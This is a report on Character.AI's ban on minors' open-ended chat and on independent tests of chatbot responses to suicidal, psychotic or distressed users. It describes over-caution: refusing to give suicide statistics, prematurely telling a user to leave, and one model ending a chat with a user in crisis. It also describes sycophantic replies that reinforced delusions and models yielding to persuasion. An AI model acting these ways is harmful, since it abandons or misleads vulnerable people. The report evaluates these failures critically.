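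Both figures leave out minors who claimed to be adults. The attorneys general argue that Character.AI lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025 and so probably recorded many minors as adults. The table assumes that two million users declared themselves minors and shows how the ban's reach would vary under hypothetical values for the true number of minors.

| Minors among 20 million users | Minors who claimed to be adults | Share reached if the age model finds none of them | Share reached if it finds half |
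|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 0.5 million | 80% | 90% |
| 4 million | 2 million | 50% | 75% |
| 6 million | 4 million | 33% | 67% |

According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, Character.AI had roughly 12 million active users by October 2026. If this count and the earlier one use the same definition, the service lost about eight million users in a year. Even if every declared minor left, that would explain at most a quarter of the loss. The rest could be adults, minors who had claimed to be adults, or both. The decline also doesn't show whether the teenagers who left gave up companion chatbots or moved to another one.

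The ban's reach also depended on the country. At the November deadline, users in Brazil, New Zealand and Canada told PiunikaWeb or fellow users online that they had seen no age checks, and some adults in the United States had not seen any either. A company spokesperson later described the ban as covering under-18s "in the U.S.", according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). Yet Australia's eSafety Commissioner tells parents that under-18s there have been unable to chat since 25 November. Character.AI may have blocked users everywhere who had said they were under 18, but at first looked for minors who hadn't said so only in the United States, which would fit all three accounts.

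### Whether minors still got through

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026, six weeks after the deadline. The complaint alleges that the ban stopped only users who admitted to being under 18, and that children could still easily reach open-ended chat by giving a false age. The company responded that it had gone "much further than the law requires" and had been talking to the attorney general's office for months.

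*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* also calls the enforcement weak and says that, anecdotally, young people still get access. If these accounts are right, some minors got past the checks, but neither source estimates how many, and there would be many such anecdotes even if the checks stopped 95% of minors.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, a bipartisan coalition of 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and other consumers in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). The states say in their filing that the ban applies only to users the company correctly identifies as minors, that people can get around it, and that it does not cover Stories. They had tried and failed to agree terms with the company before the bankruptcy. They now want any buyer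 to restrict minors' open-ended chats and to use age checks that rely on more than a stated birth date.

The states do not seem to doubt that the age model exists. Their filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*, says that the company collects "declared and inferred ages". This is a milder charge than Kentucky's, since a system can infer ages and still get many of them wrong. Someone would have to test the system, as Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's age prediction, to find out how many it gets wrong.

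Kentucky alleges that minors can use Stories to set up scenes that include explicit relationships and violence. If so, the ban on open-ended chat did not remove unsuitable content. It may still have removed the greater danger to a child in crisis, because a story, unlike an open-ended chat, does not reply when she writes that she wants to die.

### What teenagers lost

Some users objected that the ban was too broad. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* quotes one who said that many teenagers use these apps "for comfort, creativity, and getting through hard moments", rather than mainly for sexual content. Another wanted sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. Others worried about their privacy. Some users wanted more protection for minors but still thought a sudden, total ban was harmful, though the study does not measure how common that view was.

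Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step" but asked what would happen to young people who had become dependent on a character and suddenly lost access. The company phased the feature out over four weeks, starting with a two-hour daily limit. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* cites reports of teenagers spending up to seven hours a day on the service, so the initial limit immediately cut the heaviest users' time by up to five hours a day.

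For teenagers in crisis, the ban removed both the risk of a dangerous reply from a character and any comfort the character gave. They are probably safer if they turn to a parent or a helpline instead, but not if they move to a companion app with weaker safeguards, which their parents might know even less about.

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates welcomed the announcement but questioned how Character.AI would enforce it. The campaign group ParentsTogether called the announcement an important recognition of the risks but said it was unclear how the company would keep children out.

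### Did training fail, or did the lawyers step in?

Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's chief executive at the time, told Metz that the company imposed the ban partly because long, open-ended chats have "unknown aspects." He said, "We don’t know whether they’re good or bad." He also said the company would eventually have made the change anyway, because it saw the future of AI entertainment as much more than chat. He also cited OpenAI's admission that long conversations can become unpredictable.

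The company's post cited news reports and questions from regulators. According to Futurism's *Scratch That*, regulators had asked about the content teenagers might see and how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". Futurism noted that the post did not mention the lawsuits.

The ban may reflect a judgement that training could not make user-made, role-playing characters safe for minors. The sequence of events gives this reading some support. The company built a model for teenagers, used it for more than ten months, and then withdrew open-ended chat while keeping features in which characters don't converse with the child. The technical difficulties of role-play also make such a judgement plausible.

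But none of the company's stated reasons included a measurement of how often the teen model failed. Anand said the company did not know whether long chats were good or bad, which is different from saying it had tried and failed to make them safe. The company built the first version of the model in about a month, so any shortcomings are weak evidence of what a longer effort could achieve. It also announced a safety lab, which, except perhaps for publicity, it would have had little reason to do if it thought the problem could not be solved.

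The phrase about content controls suggests a different worry, that a child could spend most of her free time with an invented friend even if every reply complied with the company's policy. Training could make the friend less engrossing, but it would then be a different product. Test scores cannot show whether children should have such friends at all.

The other reading is that Character.AI gave in to months of growing legal and regulatory pressure. In August 2025, attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions wrote to Character.AI and other AI companies, promising to use "every facet of our authority" to protect children (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). In September, more families sued, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating seven chatbot companies. California passed its companion chatbot law in October. The day before the announcement, US senators introduced a bill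 to keep AI companions away from minors. The law firm Morrison Foerster said the timing suggested something "more pragmatic" than concern about emotional dependency.

Pressure explains when Character.AI acted better than it explains why the company chose a ban. Character.AI was already facing lawsuits in late 2024, but it responded then with filters and a new model. OpenAI also faced lawsuits in the autumn of 2025 but kept teenagers on ChatGPT. A ban may have been easier for Character.AI because so few of its users identified themselves as minors, whereas schoolwork is a major use of ChatGPT.

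The two readings are also compatible. A company's legal risk depends on how often its product fails badly and how much each failure costs. Training can make these failures rarer even as lawsuits make each one more expensive. A rate of one seriously harmful reply in a million would be an excellent result on any of the tests OpenAI has published. But if two million minors each got 50 replies a week, that rate would still produce 100 seriously harmful replies a week, each of which could lead to a lawsuit.

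The ban is therefore weak evidence about the limits of training. It shows that Character.AI was unwilling to accept the remaining risk for a group that made up less than a tenth of its users by declared age. The company could have made that decision with a bad model or a fairly good one. Failure rates for the teen model, from its launch to its last month, would be much better evidence.

### Adults, and the sale of the company

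Adults can still talk to the characters for as long as they like. Jain argued that the design features that foster dependence also affect people over 18, and the ban does not change those features. Users gain full access when they turn 18, even though neither they nor the characters are any different from the day before.

Some of Character.AI's changes could help adults. In 2026, it announced measures to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to support and to monitor conversations more closely, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In October, Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour that Kentucky describes and could not (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026). This suggests that the worst replies were not easy to obtain by then, though one reporter's chats would almost certainly miss a rare failure.

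CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 over another problem with adult chat. A character had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number. A person of any age who believes such a claim may put off seeing a real psychiatrist.

The bankruptcy has put the future of the safeguards in doubt. The attorneys general warned that the ban on minors' chats is voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it. In December 2026, Character.AI agreed to sell the platform for just over $32 million to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the month before, subject to court approval (Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*). Disney is paying $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, including safety systems, so the platform's new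 owner may be able to keep using the same systems. But many of the people who know how those systems work will have left, because Disney also agreed to hire at least 60 employees, most of the remaining staff (Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*).

Character.AI said that it would not transfer under-18 users' accounts or data to the buyer. If it keeps that promise, known minors will presumably lose their stories and old chats as well. The accounts of minors whom the company classed as adults would transfer with everyone else's, along with whatever those minors told the characters. The data offered for sale in November also included risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*.

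## What independent tests found after the changes

Independent researchers have also tested how chatbots respond to people in crisis, and their results are more mixed than OpenAI's. The date of each test matters because academic papers take months to appear. OpenAI released its retrained model on 3 October 2025, but tests of older models were still in the news in 2026.

### A test from August 2025 that made news in 2026

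Elaine Shen and colleagues sent ChatGPT 158 messages on 28 and 29 August 2025, five weeks before the retrained model came out. Their study, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. They wrote 79 of the messages as a person with psychosis might, covering delusions, paranoia, grandiose ideas, hallucinations and disorganised speech. The other 79 were controls of similar length and style without psychotic content.

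Shen and colleagues sent each message once to GPT-5 Auto (then the default for paying users), to GPT-4o and to the free version, and collected 474 responses. Two clinicians rated every response as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it. When the clinicians disagreed, the researchers took the midpoint and rounded it in ChatGPT's favour.

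All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages than on the controls. The odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for the free version, 14 times for GPT-4o and 9 times for GPT-5 Auto. Replies to grandiose ideas and disorganised speech were worse than replies to delusions, perhaps because a grandiose plan can look like ordinary enthusiasm.

A second analysis compared the versions directly and found an odds ratio of 26 for the free version. Dolan's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (2026) uses that figure in its title but doesn't mention when the test took place. An odds ratio of 26 doesn't mean that an inappropriate reply is 26 times as likely. If 5% of replies to the controls were inappropriate, the odds would be 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 26 gives a rate of about 58%, less than 12 times as high.

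Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they found no statistical difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The study tested each version with 79 psychotic messages, probably too few to confirm or refute OpenAI's claimed improvement of over 25%.

The test also cannot show whether the October retraining worked. The researchers noted that OpenAI had issued at least two new versions since their test, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026). The simplest outside check would be to send the same 158 messages to a later model. Shen and colleagues have published all their ratings and offer the messages on request.

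### Role-playing patients in late 2025

In December 2025, eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025) described a test by King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist posed as patients while chatting with the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-5. When one character said he was invincible and could walk through traffic, ChatGPT praised his "god-mode energy". The case closely resembles OpenAI's August example of the invincible driver. ChatGPT responded better to milder conditions, according to Macao News (2025).

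eWeek gives no date for the chats. If they took place after 3 October, ChatGPT was still failing in a situation that the retraining should have covered. If they took place earlier, they confirm what OpenAI had already admitted. Either way, role-plays by two clinicians can't show how often real users get such replies.

For its assessment of 14 November 2025, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Common Sense Media worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Its testers sent thousands of messages, using teenagers' accounts where they could. They found that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but often missed "breadcrumbs", smaller signs that emerge over several messages. Common Sense Media rated all four an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers seeking mental health support. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* reported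 that Claude was relatively good at noticing breadcrumbs, while Gemini told a user who claimed to have built a crystal ball that she had a "profound ability".

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a review for the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists the OpenAI product in this test as "ChatGPT-5", which could mean either the August or the October model. The test also covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September, so at least the Claude chats took place around the time of the retraining or later.

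### A delusion that grows over 30 days

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, tested OpenAI models from after the retraining. In November and December 2025, they sent the same 30 messages, one for each day of an invented month, to 15 models. The messages came from a fictional man who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep. Over the month he moved from odd experiences to psychotic beliefs, some about the AI itself. Four trained psychology students rated each reply.

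The table shows six of the models. The second column gives the day a model first treated the man's experiences as a possible mental health problem, and the third gives the day it began doing so firmly for at least three days in a row.

| Model | First recognition | Stable recognition | Days on which it advised him to step away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | day 3 | day 5 | 28 |
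| Claude Opus 4.5 | day 5 | day 10 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | day 7 | day 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | day 14 | day 24 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | day 22 | day 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | never | never | 0 |

GPT-5.1 Instant, the successor to the October model, recognised the problem 15 days sooner than GPT-4o, which supports OpenAI's claim to have improved on delusions. But it didn't recognise the problem consistently until day 21, only four days sooner than GPT-4o. Sterna and colleagues describe the GPT-5.1 models' behaviour as "recognition without safeguarding" because, once they consistently recognised the problem, they recommended professional help but kept presenting themselves as the man's helper and never suggested a break from the chatbot.

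The test included only one conversation per model, so chance could explain a difference of a few days. The man's messages also followed a fixed script, so a model that urged him to see a doctor on day 3 got the same message on day 4 as one that agreed with him.

Another 2026 study, *'AI Psychosis' in Context*, tested models in conversations of 116 turns. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, and that the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. Researchers at Stanford SPIRALS replayed real users' harmful chatbot conversations and had various models reply. They found that newer models did not do better on every kind of harmful behaviour.

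### Distress inside an ordinary request

Some of the hardest messages for chatbots combine distress with a request for something else. In a 2025 study by Moore and colleagues, a user mentioned losing his job and then asked a factual question whose answer could have helped him end his life. Models responded inappropriately to the study's messages at least 20% of the time on average, compared with 7% for 16 human therapists.

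The non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. It tested 77 old and new model versions, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026). Axios' *Study* (2026) reports Transluce's finding that leading models had become far less likely to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. This is the broadest outside evidence of improvement. However, most models would still help with a farewell note or a story about suicide when they should have noticed the user's distress.

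Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, measured how much chatbots' responses depend on whether a user reveals distress all at once or gradually. In June and July 2026, they ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models, all released after the October retraining except Llama 4. In each conversation, a simulated user sent 21 everyday messages, such as a request for a recipe, and also mentioned five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as not sleeping. The signs came either all in the last message or one at a time, every fifth message.

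Three mental health support workers from a London service helped write the signs, and two of them decided how strongly a model should respond in each scenario. The responses they accepted ranged from gently suggesting that the user get support to putting the task aside and dealing with the user's safety first. A language model then graded each model's final reply.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs together | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
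|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 suggested some support in 71% of the conversations with scattered signs, so its 3% result doesn't mean that it ignored the other 97% of distressed users. But the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. They also thought that a good reply was nearly the same whether the signs came together or were spread out. GPT-5.5 put the user's safety first in 31% of conversations when the signs came together, but in one of 270 when they were scattered.

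The grading covers only the last reply, so a model that had urged the user five messages earlier to see a doctor gets no credit for it. The grader was itself a Claude model, and Claude models scored best. But Peart checked 80 of its grades herself, without knowing how the user had revealed the signs, and agreed with nearly all of them, so bias towards Claude is unlikely to explain a gap of 84 percentage points.

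Peart and colleagues suggest that the companies' rules may account for the difference. In its guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information the user would want and to protect the user's interests. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model not to let assumptions about what a user values override the user's request. A model that follows OpenAI's rule closely might answer the question about pasta and not mention the sleeplessness. The researchers say their data can't confirm this, but they propose testing it by giving one model two sets of instructions, only one of which tells it to attend to the user's wellbeing.

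### Simulated teenagers who push back

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with simulated teenagers. Vals AI, which benchmarks AI models, conducted the study with researchers at Stanford. Twelve clinicians helped design it and wrote 106 scenarios. A language model then played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, all dating from 2026, after the October retraining. Another model graded the conversations on 22 criteria.

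The chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied. The failure rate fell to 24.9% when the researchers added an instruction that was based on OpenAI's principles for under-18s and told the chatbot that the user was a teenager. Without the instruction, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 14.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.4%.

These rates are higher than the failure rates for single conversations because a chatbot was counted as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of the scenario. In individual conversations, chatbots without the instruction failed 20% of the time when the teenager accepted help and 24% of the time when the teenager declined it.

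The instruction reduced encouragement of emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. However, it apparently didn't help chatbots notice indirect signs of suicide risk, which they missed 52% of the time with or without it.

Chatbots often failed to respond adequately even when they noticed a risk. Mock and colleagues had a model examine the reasoning that nine chatbots recorded before they replied. When the reasoning did not mention a risk, 66% of replies failed. The failure rate was 58% when the reasoning mentioned the risk but did not include a plan for everything the criterion required, and 14% when it included such a plan. Some chatbots noticed a risk but chose to hold back, usually because the teenager had already refused help. One reasoned that it should not push counselling again right away. The rubric counted many such replies as failures, although a therapist might also wait before raising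 the subject again.

Teenagers who argued with a chatbot's refusal often got the answer they wanted. Without the added instruction, arguing raised failure rates on diagnosis, medication and drug use by 10 to 12 percentage points.

### Tests by companies with products to sell

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, with GPT-5, which predates the retraining, and with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came after it. Four of the paper's six authors work at Slingshot AI, which sells Ash. One test used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk for an earlier study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. On the high-risk questions, GPT-5 answered directly 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%, while Ash never did. On the very high-risk questions, GPT-5.1 answered directly 14% of the time, and GPT-5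 and GPT-5.2 almost never did.

By this measure, the later models were more likely than the August model to answer high-risk questions directly. Direct answers aren't always harmful, but the result shows that the October retraining did not make every later model more cautious in every way.

The study also reused 30 prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and drug use from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group had published its own test of ChatGPT, *Fake Friend*, before the retraining. Stamatis and colleagues report that a general-purpose model gave harmful answers to 54% of the eating disorder prompts and 45% of the drug prompts, compared with 8% and 10% for Ash.

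Slingshot AI then examined 20,000 real conversations with its chatbot Ash from September and December 2025, a check that outsiders cannot do with ChatGPT. It found three in which a user mentioned self-harm and Ash offered no crisis resources, a much lower failure rate than on the test sets. This supports OpenAI's point that difficult tests overstate failures in ordinary use. But Slingshot AI was judging its own product, and it counted a case as handled if the user saw a crisis resource. Psychologists reviewed only conversations that a language model had flagged and Ash's classifier had not, so they would not have seen any case that both missed.

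Independent researchers tested 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care, and found that the chatbots fell short when users showed signs of suicide risk. The study came out in August 2025, and Scienceline covered it in April 2026 in *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds*.

Two other companies have made tests for AI developers to use. Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role-plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the highest overall score and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. Both models had more trouble with eating disorders, where the signs were subtler. Spring Health, which sells mental health care, created the other test, VERA-MH. Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked its automated grading in *AI Chatbot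 Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) by having three clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The study is mainly evidence about the grader rather than about which chatbot is safest.

### What clinicians expect beyond a hotline number

Saltz and Leibowicz describe how clinicians help a suicidal person, and little of it resembles a standard chatbot reply. Clinicians begin by asking questions, often from the Columbia scale, which separates a passive wish to be dead from active thoughts, a plan, an intention and preparations. Crisis lines also teach people without clinical training to ask whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves and has a plan. The right response depends on the answers, and a chatbot that immediately gives a phone number doesn't get them.

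Clinicians also keep talking with the person. They take the person's pain seriously but question the conclusions drawn from it. When someone says they are a burden, for example, a clinician may offer to look at the evidence with them. A sycophantic chatbot acknowledges the pain but doesn't question the conclusions.

If the danger is serious, the clinician and patient write a safety plan. It lists the patient's own warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact, and steps to keep dangerous items out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. They also describe the "warm handoff", in which a clinician personally connects the patient with the next person who will help. Research on adolescents with depression and anxiety found this more effective than an electronic referral. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected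 suicidal users directly with a human helper.

A reply can comply with a company's policy and still be clinically poor. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce one chatbot's full answer to a user who had asked about ways to die. The chatbot refused to help with material related to self-harm and linked to a suicide prevention association. A test for forbidden content would pass this answer because it contains nothing dangerous. But the answer doesn't ask whether the user is in danger, express concern or invite another message.

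*Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* summarises a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues at Sentio University. They checked whether replies acknowledged the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the person to seek help, named a specific resource and invited them to keep talking. The six models tested, all from before the retraining, often did some of these, but few consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open.

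Clinicians cannot predict who will die by suicide, even when they ask good questions. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. Some clinicians therefore doubt that anyone should sort people into risk levels. This weakens the case for having a chatbot assign a risk score, but not the case for having it ask how someone is and listen to the answer.

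### When a chatbot is too cautious

The opposite failure is to refuse, recite a script or end the conversation when a person wants to talk. In the RAND study, which also predates the retraining, Gemini would not give the annual number of suicides in the United States, and ChatGPT declined to recommend online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. Another 2025 study, by Judd and colleagues, found that OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of suicide risk, whereas clinicians would become more likely to.

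The GPT-5 models seem to have moved away from blanket refusal. In Slingshot AI's test, all three directly answered every lowest-risk question, while Ash answered only 5% of them. Avoiding direct answers gave Ash a perfect score on high-risk questions but made it unhelpful on harmless ones.

Sterna and colleagues found a different form of over-caution in Claude Haiku 4.5. On day 3, when the man had described only mild oddities, it already treated him as ill and told him to stop talking to it. It repeated that advice nearly every day. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on day 30, when he was most unwell. It used a feature that, the researchers note, Anthropic introduced for the model's welfare, not the user's.

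Ending a conversation with someone in crisis may do harm, because some people have nobody else to turn to or avoid helplines for fear of the police or involuntary hospital treatment. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that it amounts to abandoning them. Direct evidence is limited, because none of these researchers tracked what people did after a chatbot turned them away.

In a late 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults for the charity Mental Health UK, 20% of those who had used a chatbot for their mental health said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The survey relied on users' own accounts and had no comparison group. If the figures are roughly right, a chatbot that refused everyone would prevent some harm but also withdraw help, which more people reported than either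 kind of harm.

### Why outside results differ from OpenAI's

In May 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant a score of 99.9% on mental health, while Peart and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a score of 3% with scattered signs. Both scores can be accurate, because OpenAI's grader checks for forbidden content, while the support workers wanted the model to act. For example, a reply that gives the recipe and ignores the sleeplessness could pass OpenAI's test but would fail Peart and colleagues' test.

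The conversations differ too. Peart and colleagues object that OpenAI's rise from 27% to over 90% on psychosis and mania comes from conversations in which users state their distress clearly. They may be right, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI hasn't published the conversations.

Peart, Mock, Stamatis and their colleagues also all tested models through the API, which lacks the instructions, classifiers, routing and memory that ChatGPT adds. Their results may make ChatGPT look worse than it is, because it might have flagged a message or switched to a safer model, or better than it is, because the tests lacked the months of chat history that the Raines describe.

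GPT-4o was the chatbot in most of the original conversations that the Stanford researchers replayed, yet it behaved harmfully much less often when they gave it the same messages again. Part of the drop was inevitable because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly, and a second attempt will usually go better. They suspect the rest came from things the replay left out, such as memory of other conversations or the exact version of the model.

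Developers also replace models faster than researchers can publish tests of them. Peart and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in the summer of 2026, but by the time their paper appeared in November, OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and released GPT-6. A developer can nearly always reply that critics tested an old model, and this is often true. The reply would be more convincing if the developer ran the same test on the new model and published the results.

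### The dispute over access to data

Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* blames much of the ignorance in this field on the "intentional opacity" of big technology companies. Doctors have also complained about a lack of information. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched a US health system's records for psychosis that worsened after conversations with AI. The researchers found many cases after the release of GPT-4o but could not say whether the model had caused them, and they called for studies that include the patients' chat logs.

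In March 2026, the Partnership on AI brought together more than 50 people, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, at OpenAI's New York offices. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants broadly agreed it isn't enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics. Participants wanted shared tests and a neutral organisation that could store sensitive conversations and let researchers study them. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, so these views can't be attributed to any particular company.

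Companies have reasons to hold back. Saltz and Leibowicz mention legal risk and competition, and users who confide in a chatbot expect privacy. OpenAI, which is defending dozens of lawsuits, has generally answered criticism by citing its own improvements. But it has worked directly with at least one outside group, Transluce, as have Anthropic and Google, according to Axios.

Outside researchers also withhold some test material. Mock and colleagues published their rubric and instructions but not their full scenarios, some of which involve requests for suicide methods. Companies can fairly raise the same concern about their own tests, and a published test also loses its value once developers train on it. A company could still publish its results on a test held by someone else.

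Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing users' conversations, but consent can overcome it. Slingshot AI examined chats with Ash from users who had opted in, and it removed identifying details. An ethics board at New York University approved the study. OpenAI already samples users' conversations, and it could likewise ask some of those users for permission to show their conversations to independent clinicians.
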